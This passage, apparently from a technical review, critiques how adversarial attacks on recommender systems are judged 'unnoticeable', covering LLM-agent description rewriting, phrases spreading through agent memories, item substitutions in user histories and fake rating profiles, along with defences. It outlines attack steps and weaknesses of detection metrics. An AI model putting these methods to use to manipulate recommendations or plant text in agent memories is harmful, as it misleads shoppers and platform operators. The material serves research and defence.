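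On two Amazon datasets and three recommenders, the promoted item reached the top 20 for an average of 38.4% of users. The best competing attack in each case averaged 19.9%. Each user's list ranked only about 100 candidates, so a random order would put any given item in the top 20 for about 20% of users. The tables don't include results without an attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the 38.4% is due to the attack.

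The next table gives the perplexity of the descriptions. DrunkAgent is an earlier attack that adds specially chosen trigger text to a description.

| | CDs and vinyl | Films and television |
|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions, average | 28.78 | 72.85 |
| Original descriptions, lowest to highest | 10.31–90.02 | 12.91–374.28 |
| DrunkAgent | 49.93 | 50.65 |
| VirusCascade | 32.22 | 39.35 |

Hao and colleagues point out that VirusCascade falls within the range of the original descriptions. But DrunkAgent does too, and human raters flagged its texts noticeably more often. The range for films is so wide that almost any readable text would fall within it.

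Hao and colleagues also treat lower perplexity as better. That is reasonable for avoiding garbled text, but the constraint is that the text should not stand out from genuine text, and unusually smooth text may itself be a sign that a machine wrote it. On the film data, VirusCascade's perplexity is about 33 points below the average for the original text and DrunkAgent's is about 22 points below, so DrunkAgent's text is more typical by this measure.

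These scores are hard to interpret for two more reasons. First, perplexity depends on the language model that calculates it. In a comparison of language models, the lowest score for an unaltered CD description was 10.31 in one setting and 21.64 in another. Second, the attack generates several candidate descriptions and picks one partly for its naturalness, which Hao and colleagues suggest estimating by perplexity. If perplexity is used this way, a good score partly reflects the selection.

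A normal average perplexity can also hide individual words that look out of place. Hao and colleagues tested VirusCascade against ONION, a defence that deletes words whose removal makes a text easier to predict. On the CD data, the promoted item reached the top 20 for an average of 22.0% of users, compared with about 46% without the defence. Hao and colleagues caution that the defences also change how the recommender works, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the drop suggests that a filter based on perplexity can find something to remove even when a text's average perplexity is normal.

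### Overlap with the original

VirusCascade's descriptions scored 0.321 on ROUGE-1, 0.109 on ROUGE-2 and 0.268 on ROUGE-L for CDs, and slightly less for films. Hao and colleagues present these scores, the highest of the three attacks compared, as evidence that the attack preserves the content. However, only about a third of the words and a tenth of the word pairs remained, so the attack rewrote most of the text. The harmless paraphrase of the tuner sentence had similar scores, but a false description could have them too.

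Low overlap between the old and new descriptions is not suspicious on its own, because sellers often rewrite their descriptions and shoppers see only the current version. A platform that keeps old versions could compare them and find an almost complete rewrite, but it would then have to decide whether the new claims are true.

The scores of the other attacks also look odd. TextFooler replaces individual words with similar ones, so many of the original phrases should survive. Yet its ROUGE-2 score was zero on both datasets, meaning no two neighbouring words survived. Either the descriptions were very short or the attack replaced far more than a few words, and in both cases TextFooler is a weak baseline for VirusCascade.

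### Human raters

Hao and colleagues also asked 20 people to judge descriptions of CDs and vinyl records. Each person read 120 descriptions in random order, 40 of them original, 40 rewritten by DrunkAgent and 40 rewritten by VirusCascade. This gave 800 judgements for each kind of description.

| | Flagged as manipulated | Factual consistency, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 4.31 |
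| DrunkAgent | 28.7% | 4.02 |
| VirusCascade | 21.9% | 4.16 |

This is the most relevant of the three tests because it includes genuine text for comparison and involves actual readers. The DrunkAgent result also shows that the raters could sometimes recognise manipulated text, but they flagged VirusCascade's descriptions only slightly more often than the originals. If VirusCascade rewrote ten of a shop's 1,000 descriptions, then at these rates the raters would flag about two of the ten, along with about 191 genuine ones.

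The difference between 21.9% and 19.3% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, if we treat the 800 judgements of each kind as independent. The data are consistent with no difference, but also with VirusCascade's descriptions being flagged about a third more often than the originals. Hao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.25, but only for the factual consistency scores. That test found no clear difference, which doesn't show that the two kinds of description are equally accurate.

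The raters' task also differed from shopping. They were looking for manipulation, so they probably flagged more texts than ordinary shoppers would. But they could judge only whether a claim sounded right. Hao and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a seller who promotes a low-quality sleep aid. A fluent description of how well it works might easily pass such a test, and customers would learn that it was false only after using the product. CDs are a milder case because their descriptions contain few claims that could harm anyone.

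A stricter test would give raters reliable facts about the product and ask whether the description claims anything that the facts don't support. Raters would then reject "forty hours" in the tuner example and accept the paraphrase.

### Unchanged recommendation accuracy

Hao and colleagues cite, as a fourth piece of evidence of stealth, that the recommender's overall accuracy hardly changed. On the CD data with AgentCF, one of the three recommenders, the hidden item appeared in the top 20 for 26% of users without an attack and 25% with VirusCascade. They argue that an operator who watches only such figures would not notice the attack.

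That is probably true, but the figures cover 100 users, so the difference is one person. VirusCascade put its item in the top 20 for 37% of users in the same test. One extra item takes one of 20 places, so it seldom displaces the item that a user chose. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether an attack promotes an item or how its text reads. Accuracy under DrunkAgent was 22%, within the range for the other attacks (15% to 29%), although raters flagged its descriptions more often than VirusCascade's.

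### Text that nobody reads

The stealth tests for VirusCascade cover only the item's description, but these recommenders also store text about each user. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues added one artificial user whose memory contained four rare phrases, and removed that user after the first of five rounds of interactions. After the first round, 2% of the 100 real users had at least one of the phrases in their memories. By the fifth round, 38% did, compared with 2% in a run without the artificial user.

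A real attacker couldn't write phrases directly into a memory, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well an attack would work. It does show how text spreads inside such a system, and that a recommender's text can change in many places that no reader sees. Hao and colleagues assume that attackers can't read the memories of even their own fake accounts, so ordinary users presumably can't read theirs. Human perception therefore can't define "unnoticeable" for these memories unless the service lets users see them. If it did, a user could object to a line about music she has never listened to, which she could hardly do with an embedding of 64 numbers.

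## When is an edit to a real user's history small enough?

Editing a real user's history is the attack on clicks and ratings most similar to altering the panda image. The model is already trained, and the attacker changes only part of an existing input. With a sequence model, the edit takes effect immediately. This setting still needs a counterpart to ε, a rule that separates small edits from large ones.

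### A limit on the number of changes and a limit on each change

Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022) proposed such a rule in *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*. Let x be a user's history, x′ the edited history, y the item the user chose next and t an item that the attacker wants to promote. The model f gives every item in the catalogue a probability of coming next, and the loss L is large when it gives the stated item a low probability. To spoil the recommendations, the attacker looks for

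x′ = argmax L(f(x′), y),

and to promote t, for

x′ = argmin L(f(x′), t).

Both searches have the same two constraints:

Hamming(x, x′) ≤ z, and CosSim(xᵢ, xᵢ′) ≥ τ for every position i.

The Hamming limit lets the attacker replace at most z items. CosSim is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the old and new items, so it ranges from 1 when they point the same way, through 0 at a right angle, to −1 when they point in opposite directions. Yue and colleagues set z to 1 or 2 and the minimum similarity τ to 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees. They want to keep the edited history from looking malicious and each new item from looking like an outlier.

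The limit z works like an L0 limit on an image, capping the number of changes but not how far any single entry may move. The similarity rule does restrict how far each entry may move, so it is closer to an L∞ limit.

The Hamming distance suits substitutions better than additions. If an intruder plays one new film at the end of a ten-film history, the new history has eleven entries and the distance is undefined. If the model keeps only the latest ten films, each remaining film shifts by one place, and the distance can be as large as ten. Yue and colleagues handle additions by inserting an item and then letting the attack replace it.

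Substitution also requires more access than addition. A film played today is normally added to the end of the history, so replacing one from last March means deleting the old record and writing a new one with the old date. Yue and colleagues mention malware and forged browser requests as possible ways to alter a history, but a forged request can probably add a click far more easily than it can rewrite one. Substitution, the edit most similar to changing pixels in an image, may therefore be among the harder ones to carry out.

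### From a gradient to a real item

The attack assumes full access to the model and works in four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of each item in the history.
2. Select the z positions with the longest gradients, because the output is most sensitive to changes there.
3. Shift every number in the selected embeddings by 1, in the direction that helps the attacker.
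4. Compare each shifted embedding with every item in the catalogue. Exclude the items whose similarity to the original is below τ, and insert the most similar item that remains.

The shift in step 3 is large, but it only sets a direction. The size of the final change depends on z and τ, because the attack ends with real items.

The five films from the earlier example illustrate the similarity rule in step 4. Suppose the attack has selected film B, whose embedding is (0.9, 0.4), and the loss falls when the first number decreases and the second increases. The shifted embedding is then (−0.1, 1.4).

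| Candidate | Similarity to film B | Allowed if τ = 0.5 | Similarity to the shifted embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 0.950 | Yes | 0.028 |
| Film B | 1.000 | Yes | 0.340 |
| Film C | 0.985 | Yes | 0.173 |
| Film D | 0.495 | No | 0.985 |
| Film E | 0.406 | No | 0.997 |

The rule prevents the attack from replacing B with E, which it would otherwise use, and D misses the threshold by 0.005. Of the three films left, B is closest to the shifted embedding, so the procedure, followed literally, puts B back and wastes one of its changes. An implementation that excludes the original film would choose C, which hardly moves in the direction the attacker wants.

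The attack calculates the gradient only once, so when z is 2, it chooses the two replacements separately, without checking their combined effect.

### How many edits do the two limits allow?

If an attacker can change up to z = 2 films in a history of ten, using a catalogue of 3,706, there are 37,050 ways to change one film (ten positions with 3,705 replacements each) and 617,716,125 ways to change two (45 pairs of positions with 3,705 replacements at each position). If each film can be replaced only by one of k sufficiently similar films, the total is 10k + 45k². These counts include edits that leave the same film in the history more than once.

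| Similar films for each entry (k) | Edits with one change | Edits with two changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,705 (no similarity rule) | 37,050 | 617,716,125 | 617,753,175 |
| 1,235 | 12,350 | 68,635,125 | 68,647,475 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 450,000 | 451,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 18,000 | 18,200 |
| 1 | 10 | 45 | 55 |

With 20 similar films per entry, the rule reduces the number of possible edits by a factor of about 34,000, to 18,200. A computer could score all of them, which would show how much the single gradient calculation misses.

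k depends on the embeddings as well as the threshold. If embeddings had two numbers and pointed in random directions, a third of all films, or 1,235, would lie within 60 degrees of a given film. With 64 random numbers, the share would be about one in 90,000, and only about one film in 25 would have any permitted substitute. Trained embeddings form clusters, so k should be higher in practice than in the 64-number case. Even so, τ = 0.5 can allow many substitutes in one model and almost none in another. Readers would learn more from the number of permitted substitutes than from τ.

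### How much damage one or two substitutions did

Yue and colleagues tested the attack on four sequence models. NARM processes the history one item at a time, while SASRec, BERT4Rec and Locker are transformers, which weigh the items in the history against each other. They used data on Amazon purchases of beauty products, two sets of MovieLens film ratings, music listening on Last.fm and games from the Steam store. For the attacks that promote an item, they averaged the results over 15 target items of varying popularity.

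The table gives averages over the four models. The accuracy columns show how often the user's real next item was in the top ten, and the promotion columns show how often the target item was.

| Data | Average history | Substitutions allowed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Target before | Target after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 9 | 1 | 51% | 34% | 14% | 33% |
| MovieLens 1M | 165 | 2 | 79% | 32% | 15% | 39% |
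| MovieLens 20M | 144 | 1 | 94% | 90% | 16% | 20% |
| Last.fm | 9,739 | 1 | 81% | 76% | 15% | 27% |
| Steam | 13 | 1 | 83% | 68% | 15% | 27% |

The attack did the most damage on MovieLens 1M, even though it changed only two films in histories of up to 200. Yue and colleagues conclude that dense datasets, in which users have interacted with a larger share of the items, are generally more robust, but MovieLens 1M is the second densest of the five. It was also the only one with two substitutions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of density from that of the number of substitutions.

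The same edit budget can also be a much larger change in one dataset than in another. One substitution replaces 11% of an average Beauty history. On Last.fm, the models take at most the latest 50 tracks as input, so one substitution replaces about 2% of that input.

The promotion figures probably overstate what an attacker would achieve on a real service. If a model ranks all 3,416 films in this version of MovieLens 1M, the average film appears in the top ten for only 0.3% of users. The targets were in the top ten for 15% of users before any attack, which suggests the models ranked them against a much smaller set of candidates.

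SimAlter, a 2021 attack by some of the same researchers, adds the target item and similar items to a user's history. With so few changes, it barely affected accuracy, lowering NARM's from 81.5% to 81.3% on MovieLens 1M.

### Two defences

Yue and colleagues proposed two ways to train a more resistant model, and both use mixtures of items that no user could enter. Dirichlet neighbourhood sampling lists each item's neighbours, which are the items with a similarity of at least 0.5, and the neighbours of those neighbours. During training it replaces half of the items in each history, each with a random blend of its neighbours' embeddings. If no neighbour reaches this threshold, the method uses the most similar items instead.

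Including neighbours of neighbours widens the region considerably. Two steps of 60 degrees can add up to 120 degrees, where the cosine similarity is −0.5, so an item two steps away may point in a partly opposite direction.

Their adversarial training searches for the blend of items that raises the loss most, instead of drawing one at random. Each update starts from the current vector, initially an item's one-hot vector, and moves it in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then sets negative entries to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. After three updates, the model trains on both the resulting mixture and the clean history. Unlike the attack, this search can use any item in the catalogue.

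Adversarial training reduced the drop in ranking accuracy (NDCG@10) by an average of 34.4%, and neighbourhood sampling reduced it by 28.5%. Adversarial training gave the best result in 30 of 40 comparisons and hardly affected accuracy on clean histories. Clean NDCG@10 fell from 0.601 to 0.576 for NARM and changed by less than 0.01 for the other three models.

Adversarial training only partly protected the model. On MovieLens 1M, the attack lowered the share of users with their real next item in the top ten by an average of 46 percentage points before adversarial training and 26 points after it. The protection was weaker when the attack promoted popular items. Adversarial training reduced the attack's gain in NDCG@10 by 74% for the least popular third of items, 58% for the middle third and 27% for the most popular third. The paper's introduction mentions reductions of over 50%, which matches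 the less popular targets but not the overall average.

### Similar according to which model?

The weakest part of the definition is that Yue and colleagues calculate similarity from the embeddings of the model they are attacking, so whether a change counts as small depends on that model. This circularity affects the results in several ways.

Embeddings reflect what helped the model predict the next item. Shampoo and conditioner may end up close together because people buy them in the same circumstances, although nobody would use one in place of the other. A rule that allows swaps only between items with nearby embeddings lets an attacker swap two unlike films if the model has wrongly placed them together. It may also forbid swapping two editions of an album, which most listeners would accept, if the model has failed to learn that they are the same music.

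Two models that make identical recommendations can even give different similarities between items. In the five-film example, halving the first number in every film's embedding and doubling it in every user's leaves all the scores unchanged, so Ana's score for film A is still 0.91 and her score for D is still 0.19. But the similarity between films B and D rises from 0.495 to 0.70, and between B and E from 0.41 to 0.66, so both substitutions go from forbidden to allowed. Training usually produces one of these versions rather than the other because it penalises large numbers, but that penalty has nothing to do with how alike the films are.

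Defences are harder to evaluate for the same reason. A defence produces a new model with new embeddings, which changes the attacker's list of permitted substitutes. Suppose training spread the items out until no two reached a similarity of 0.5. The attacker would have no permitted edits, and the model would appear perfectly robust even if it gave absurd recommendations after any real change. There is no evidence that this happened in Yue and colleagues' tests, but their comparison doesn't separate the improvement due to better resistance from the improvement due to a shorter list of permitted edits.

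The list of possible substitutes may also vary from item to item. Yue and colleagues suggest that popular items are more vulnerable because they have more neighbours, which gives the attacker more substitutes to choose from. If they are right, part of the difference in vulnerability between popular and unpopular items comes from the constraint itself.

A researcher could avoid most of this by fixing the list of permitted substitutes before training any of the models under test. The list might come from genre and release date, or from viewing records that the models never use. The same edits would then be permitted against every model and defence. The list might still match human judgement poorly, but it would no longer depend on the model under attack.

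Even with a perfect measure of similarity, a further problem would remain, because the rule compares the new item only with the one it replaces. In a history of nine crime films and one cartoon, the rule allows replacing the cartoon with another cartoon but not with a tenth crime film, although the crime film would make the history look more ordinary.

### What later attacks kept and dropped

Later papers on attacking sequence models mostly keep a limit on the number of changes and drop the similarity rule.

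Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced INFAttack in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*. This poisoning attack adds one or two items to the end of users' histories before the service trains its model. For each history, it estimates how adding each item in the catalogue would change the trained model. It does this with an influence function, a formula that estimates the effect of changing one training example without retraining the model. Because INFAttack considers only items in the catalogue, it never has to convert a shifted embedding into a real item.

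Du and colleagues limit the number of added items so that the recommender still works well afterwards, but they don't restrict which items are added. The limit keeps the edit to each history small, but the attack edits every user's history, so the attacker needs access to every account on the service. On MovieLens 1M, adding two films per person creates 12,080 false records across 6,040 accounts. On Amazon Beauty, adding one product per person increases the data by about 11%.

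The effect on accuracy was sometimes large too. With NARM on MovieLens 1M, the share of users whose real next film was in the top ten fell from 65% to 62%, but with BERT4Rec it fell from 70% to 55%. A service would probably investigate a 15-point drop.

INFAttack promoted its target more effectively than the attack by Yue and colleagues in almost every test. With NARM on MovieLens 1M, the target was in the top ten for 14% of users before any attack, 32% after Yue and colleagues' attack and 47% after INFAttack. But the two attacks may not have been tested under the same conditions. For NARM on Last.fm and MovieLens 20M, Du and colleagues' figures for the older attack match the 2022 figures to three decimal places. In the 2022 experiments, the attack edited the input of an already trained model. If Du and colleagues reused those figures, they compared an attack on a fixed model with one that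 works through training.

In *Potent but Stealthy*, Su, Nan and colleagues (2025) edit 10% of the training histories and replace at most two items in each, or one on Amazon Beauty. Their attack, CREAT, always inserts the target item. It favors positions where the target's embedding is far from those of the surrounding items, because this trains the model to link the target with a wider range of tastes. CREAT therefore favors the kind of change that Yue and colleagues meant to prevent by requiring a new item to resemble the one it replaces.

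Su and colleagues use a different condition to keep the edits inconspicuous. They measure how far the edited history is from the original, both as a whole and in short runs of neighbouring items. They do this with a form of optimal transport, which calculates the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Because the condition covers the whole history, it can detect a disturbed pattern that a count would miss. But they calculate the distance from the attacked model's own representations, so the circularity remains.

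Another difficulty is that the threshold is not fixed. Su and colleagues set it to the average of the measure over a group of trial edits, plus a multiple of its standard deviation. If all the trial edits are conspicuous, the limit becomes looser, so meeting it does not show that an edit is small. The condition does restrict the attack, though. In one set of runs with NARM on Beauty data, removing it raised the target's hit ratio from 56% to 63%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 15% in the main results, so only the direction of the change seems informative.

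Su and colleagues also tested the adversarial training of Yue and colleagues. It lowered the hit ratio of Yue's own attack by 39% with NARM and 51% with BERT4Rec, but it lowered CREAT's by only 27% and 26%. A defence that trains on mixtures of items seems to help less against an attack that chooses its edits differently.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make an objection similar to the one about circularity in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*. They argue that attacks which choose items by closeness of embeddings ignore how the items relate in the real world, and they give the example of a smart speaker added to promote a pair of running headphones. Their own attack scores each candidate item by

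S(j) = w_g · sim_g(j) + w_s · s(j | t).

The first term measures how well item j matches the direction of the gradient, and the second measures how often j appears with the target item t in past records. The weights w_g and w_s add up to 1.

Records of what people bought together come from outside the model, so the second term partly avoids the circularity. But the term is only a soft preference that a strong enough gradient can outweigh, and it compares j with the target instead of with the user's history. The attack also makes more changes than its predecessors, adding ten films on MovieLens and two items on Beauty and Steam. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 1% of the sequence length, but ten films are about 6% of an average MovieLens history and two items are 22% of an average Beauty history.

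Their evidence that the edits look natural is one MovieLens user, for whom the attack promotes the film *Montana*. They rate their edit as highly stealthy and an older attack's as poor, partly because the older attack adds *Montana* three times. But their list adds *Montana* twice and repeats two other films, so six of its eleven entries belong to repeated titles. MovieLens records one rating per person for each film, so a simple search for duplicates would find either edit.

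| Attack | What it changes | Limit on the count | Condition on the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Replaces items in the history a trained model receives | 1 or 2 per history | Similarity of at least 0.5 in the attacked model's embeddings |
| Du and colleagues | Adds items to every training history | 1 or 2 per history | None |
| Su and colleagues | Replaces items with the target in 10% of training histories | 1 or 2 per history | Limited shift in the attacked model's representations |
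| Zhang and colleagues | Adds items to the history a trained model receives | 2 or 10 per history | Preference for items that often occur with the target |

None of the four limits is a stricter version of another, so a model that resists an attack under one limit may still be vulnerable to attacks under the others.

### Checking a similarity rule against people

Researchers who attack language models by replacing words in a sentence faced the same problem. Yue and colleagues note the parallel and say the main difference is that words have synonyms and items do not. An attack on text can take substitutes from a synonym list or from word embeddings, but either source can be wrong, so someone has to check whether the new sentence still means the same thing.

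*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), by Morris and colleagues, proposed having judges compare the original and altered texts and rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that the edit preserved the meaning. An edit passes if its average score reaches a set threshold. Morris and colleagues object to simply asking whether two sentences are similar, because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. The same objection applies to counting the changed items in a user's history.

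*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) summarises the four kinds of constraint that Morris and colleagues distinguish. An edit should preserve the meaning, add no grammatical errors, overlap enough with the original, and not look suspicious in its context. For example, a Shakespearean synonym in a modern academic paper preserves the meaning but looks out of place.

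Most of these have a counterpart for histories:

- **Overlap** corresponds to the Hamming limit.
- **Grammar** corresponds to the rules that every genuine history obeys. A film watched before its release or rated twice by the same person breaks them, and a program can check this without any embeddings.
- **Suspicion** corresponds to whether an item fits the rest of the history, which the cosine rule doesn't measure.
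- **Meaning** is the hardest to translate, since a history stands for a taste that only the user knows.

Yue and colleagues use the cosine rule to approximate how similar items are, but they do not ask people whether the substitutes seem alike. The papers on the other three sequence attacks report no such test either. The test would be fairly easy to run because the rule only compares pairs of items. A researcher could draw pairs of films with similarities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and ask people who have seen both whether someone who chose one would plausibly have chosen the other. Random pairs would give a baseline. If people accepted pairs at 0.5 no more often than random ones, the threshold would not reflect similarity as people judge it.

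Such a study should cover several models, since the same pair can have a similarity of 0.495 in one and 0.70 in another. It should also cover different kinds of product. Film viewers can probably say whether two thrillers would appeal to the same person, but for two shampoos the answer may depend on hair type, price or an allergy, none of which appears in the purchase history.

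## What makes an invented user profile look real?

Researchers can compare an invented profile only with genuine users as a group, so they have to choose which of those users' characteristics it should share. A profile can look ordinary on some characteristics and very odd on others.

### Profiles built by rule

Early attackers filled in their fake profiles by simple rules. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested two such rules on 999,799 ratings that 7,463 MovieLens users had given to 3,404 films. In both, every fake user gives the promoted films five stars. The rules differ in how they rate everything else:

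- A RandomBot draws every rating from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.6 stars and a standard deviation of 1.1, the values for the dataset as a whole.
- An AverageBot draws each rating from a normal distribution around that film's own average, again with a standard deviation of 1.1.

Two films in the data average 1.72 and 4.49 stars. RandomBots would give both about 3.6 on average, while AverageBots would follow each film's real average, which many sites publish. Later papers call these strategies the random attack and the average attack. In a bandwagon attack, the fake users also give top ratings to a few very popular items, so that they have rated some of the same items as many real users.

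Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (2005), described attacks by how much of the real data's distribution the fake profiles reproduce. The extreme case is the perfect knowledge attack, in which the fake profiles match real ones in everything except the rating of the promoted item. In their example, a reader named Alice has rated four books 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fake user copies these ratings and adds a 1.0 for the promoted book. The recommender bases its prediction on the user most similar to Alice, so her predicted rating for the promoted book rises from 0.0 to 1.0. Burke and colleagues doubt that a real attacker could know this much.

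As Burke and colleagues point out, the random attack matches ratings overall but not for individual items. The average attack corrects this but introduces a smaller error. It uses the standard deviation of all ratings, 1.1, which includes the differences between good and bad films. Ratings of a single film should on average vary less, so AverageBots typically disagree about a film more than real users do.

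Lam and Riedl did not try to make their bots hard to detect. The average user had rated about 134 films, but every bot rated all the films in the system, because the recommender gave little weight to users who had rated few of the same films. A hundred bots would add only 1.3% to the number of users, but their 340,400 ratings would add 34% to the data.

The attack promoted 22 films. In a recommender that compares users with each other, adding 100 AverageBots raised the average number of these films in each user's top 40 from 0.57 to about 11.5. In a recommender that compares items, the same attack raised the average only from 0.24 to about 0.5.

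### Limits on the number and length of profiles

Most later researchers limit attack size and profile size, which for the 100 bots were 100 users and about 3,400 ratings each. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, also divide the items in a fake profile into three kinds:

- The target item is the one that the attacker wants to promote or demote.
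- Selected items are ones that the attacker picks on purpose and puts in every fake profile, such as the bestsellers in a bandwagon attack.
- Filler items make the profile look ordinary and differ from one fake profile to the next.

Lin and colleagues limit the number of fake profiles and the number of ratings in each because larger attacks cost more, so the limits only indirectly constrain how real the profiles look. If each of Lam and Riedl's 100 bots had rated 134 films, the attack would have added 1.3% to the ratings instead of 34%, and no profile would have been unusually long. But fake profiles that all have the same length may stand out as a group, because real users differ widely in how much they rate.

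The counts also don't determine which items the fake users rate or what ratings they give. Sixty fake users who each give five stars to the same 166 films have a reasonable attack size and an average profile size for MovieLens, but anyone who compared two of the profiles would suspect them. Lin and colleagues similarly criticize the rule-based attacks for generating profiles that show no individual taste, so even simple checks can find them.

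### Fake users from a generative network

Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018), in *Adversarial Recommendation*, replaced the rules with a model that learns from real profiles. The fake users should be unnoticeable, meaning that reasonable measures, such as the distribution of ratings, should not distinguish them from real users. They should also achieve the attacker's goal, for example lowering the predicted rating of a competitor's film.

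They describe the attack as a repeated game. The recommender trains on all its ratings without distinguishing real ones from fake ones. The attacker chooses a small table of fake profiles, in which each cell holds a rating from 1 to 5, or a 0 for a film the fake user hasn't rated. The attacker tries to choose profiles that minimise a loss, f_A, which depends on the recommender's predictions after it has trained on them.

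Christakopoulou and Banerjee first made the fake users realistic and then adjusted them to serve the attack, which is simpler than training a single model for both goals at once.

For the first stage they used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into fake samples, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can do no better than guess. They used a design meant for pictures, so they arranged each user's 3,706 film ratings as a picture of 34 by 109 cells. The brightness of a cell ran from −1 for an unrated film to 1 for five stars. This design detects patterns among neighbouring cells, but two films may be neighbours in this grid only because of their ID numbers.

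To check the result, they generated 700 fake users and compared them with the real ones. They measured the distance between the real and fake ratings of each film and averaged it over all films. They also compared the ten largest eigenvalues of a matrix that records how the ratings of each pair of films vary together. These eigenvalues summarise how strongly the ratings follow a few common patterns. By the end of training, the average distance was close to zero and the eigenvalues were similar.

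### The distance for one film

The distance between real and fake ratings compares two lists of six numbers, which give the share of users who left the film unrated or gave it one, two, three, four or five stars. Call the real shares P and the fake ones Q. Christakopoulou and Banerjee used two measures:

total variation distance = ½ · Σ |P − Q|,

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ · D(P‖M) + ½ · D(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2 and D(P‖M) = Σ P · log(P/M).

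Here is an invented film that the fake users like somewhat too much.

| | Unrated | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users (P) | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Fake users (Q) | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Absolute difference | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Midpoint (M) | 0.75 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.10 |

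The differences add up to 0.26, so the total variation distance is 0.13. This is also the largest difference in the probability of any event. Here that event is a rating of four or five stars, with probability 0.12 among real users and 0.25 among fake ones.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the lists P and Q are, on average, from their midpoint M. With logarithms to base 2, D(P‖M) is about 0.035 and D(Q‖M) about 0.042, so the divergence is about 0.038. Like the total variation distance, it runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. The divergence is much smaller than the total variation distance here, so a value "close to 0" means different things for the two measures.

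Averaging the total variation distance over all films makes small values easy to reach, because the average MovieLens film has ratings from only about 4.5% of users. If the fake users rated nothing, the distance for each film would equal the share of real users who had rated it, and the average would be about 0.045. A set of empty profiles would therefore look very close to real users by this measure.

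The average also hides how much the fake and real users differ on the promoted film, which matters most to the attacker. Suppose every fake user rates that film and only 0.1% of real users do. The distance for the film is at least 0.999, but it adds only 0.00027 to the average over 3,706 films. It would be better to report the largest distance as well as the average, and to compare both with the values for 64 real users drawn at random, since any small group differs a little from the whole.

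### What 64 fake users achieved

In the second stage, Christakopoulou and Banerjee started from 64 generated users, which made up 6.3% of all accounts in the smaller of their two MovieLens datasets and 1% in the larger. They repeatedly adjusted the fake ratings in the direction that lowered f_A. They estimated this direction by making several small changes to the fake ratings, partly retraining the recommender after each one, and comparing the results.

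After each adjustment, Christakopoulou and Banerjee set any rating below 0 to 0 and any rating above 5 to 5, and they rounded the ratings to whole numbers whenever they evaluated f_A. This clipping only keeps each rating within the scale, so a table in which all 64 users gave every film five stars would pass, although they say it keeps the fake distribution from moving away from the real one. The second stage did not enforce the unnoticeability goal, but they measured the average distances afterwards and report that these stayed close to 0.

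| Aim | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower one user's predicted rating of a film she hasn't rated | 70 films | The prediction fell for all but 2 |
| Move a user's top recommendation out of first place | 135 users | Failed for 1 |
| Move a user's top recommendation out of the top ten | 55 users | Failed for 2 |
| Lower a film's average predicted rating by at least 1 among everyone who hasn't rated it | 29 films | Succeeded for 6; the average did not fall at all for another 6 |

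Attacks on a single user's prediction nearly always worked, but attacking everyone's predictions was much harder because the fake users raised some predictions and lowered others. For the film *The Joy Luck Club*, Christakopoulou and Banerjee targeted only the user with the highest predicted rating. The average prediction fell by 0.48 among all users who hadn't rated the film and by 8 among the five with the highest predictions, but rose by nearly 6 among the five with the lowest. This may be enough for an attacker, since only users with high predictions would have seen the film in their lists.

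These numbers also raise doubts about the recommender, because a prediction can fall by 8 on a five-star scale only if the model predicts ratings outside that scale. For the targeted user's favourite films, the average fall was more than 60.

The recommender in their later experiments was also inaccurate. In one experiment, they used the fake users to equalise the recommender's accuracy for women and men, and its average error fell from 1.299 stars for women and 1.339 for men to 1.281 for both. But in Lam and Riedl's MovieLens data, which has a standard deviation of 1.1, always guessing the mean rating would give an average error of at most 1.1 stars. A recommender that does worse than this is probably unusually easy to disturb, so 64 fake users might achieve much less against a well-trained one.

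The attacker also needs a lot of information. Christakopoulou and Banerjee assume the attacker knows the real ratings and how the recommender trains, and can ask it for predictions as often as needed. They left tests against defences to future work.

### Matching each film separately is not enough

The average distance compares the two groups one film at a time, so it doesn't capture which films the same person rates. Collaborative filtering depends on this information.

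Suppose half of the real users have given five stars to both a film and its sequel, and the other half have seen neither. Each fake user has given five stars to exactly one of the two, half of them to the first film and half to the sequel.

| | Share of real users | Share of fake users |
|---|---|---|
| Rated both films | 50% | 0% |
| Rated neither film | 50% | 0% |
| Rated only the first film | 0% | 50% |
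| Rated only the sequel | 0% | 50% |
| *Rated the first film, alone or with the sequel* | 50% | 50% |
| *Rated the sequel, alone or with the first film* | 50% | 50% |

A film-by-film comparison uses only the last two rows. These rows are identical, so the total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are both zero for each film. In the first four rows, no fake profile matches any real one, so both measures equal 1, their maximum, on complete profiles.

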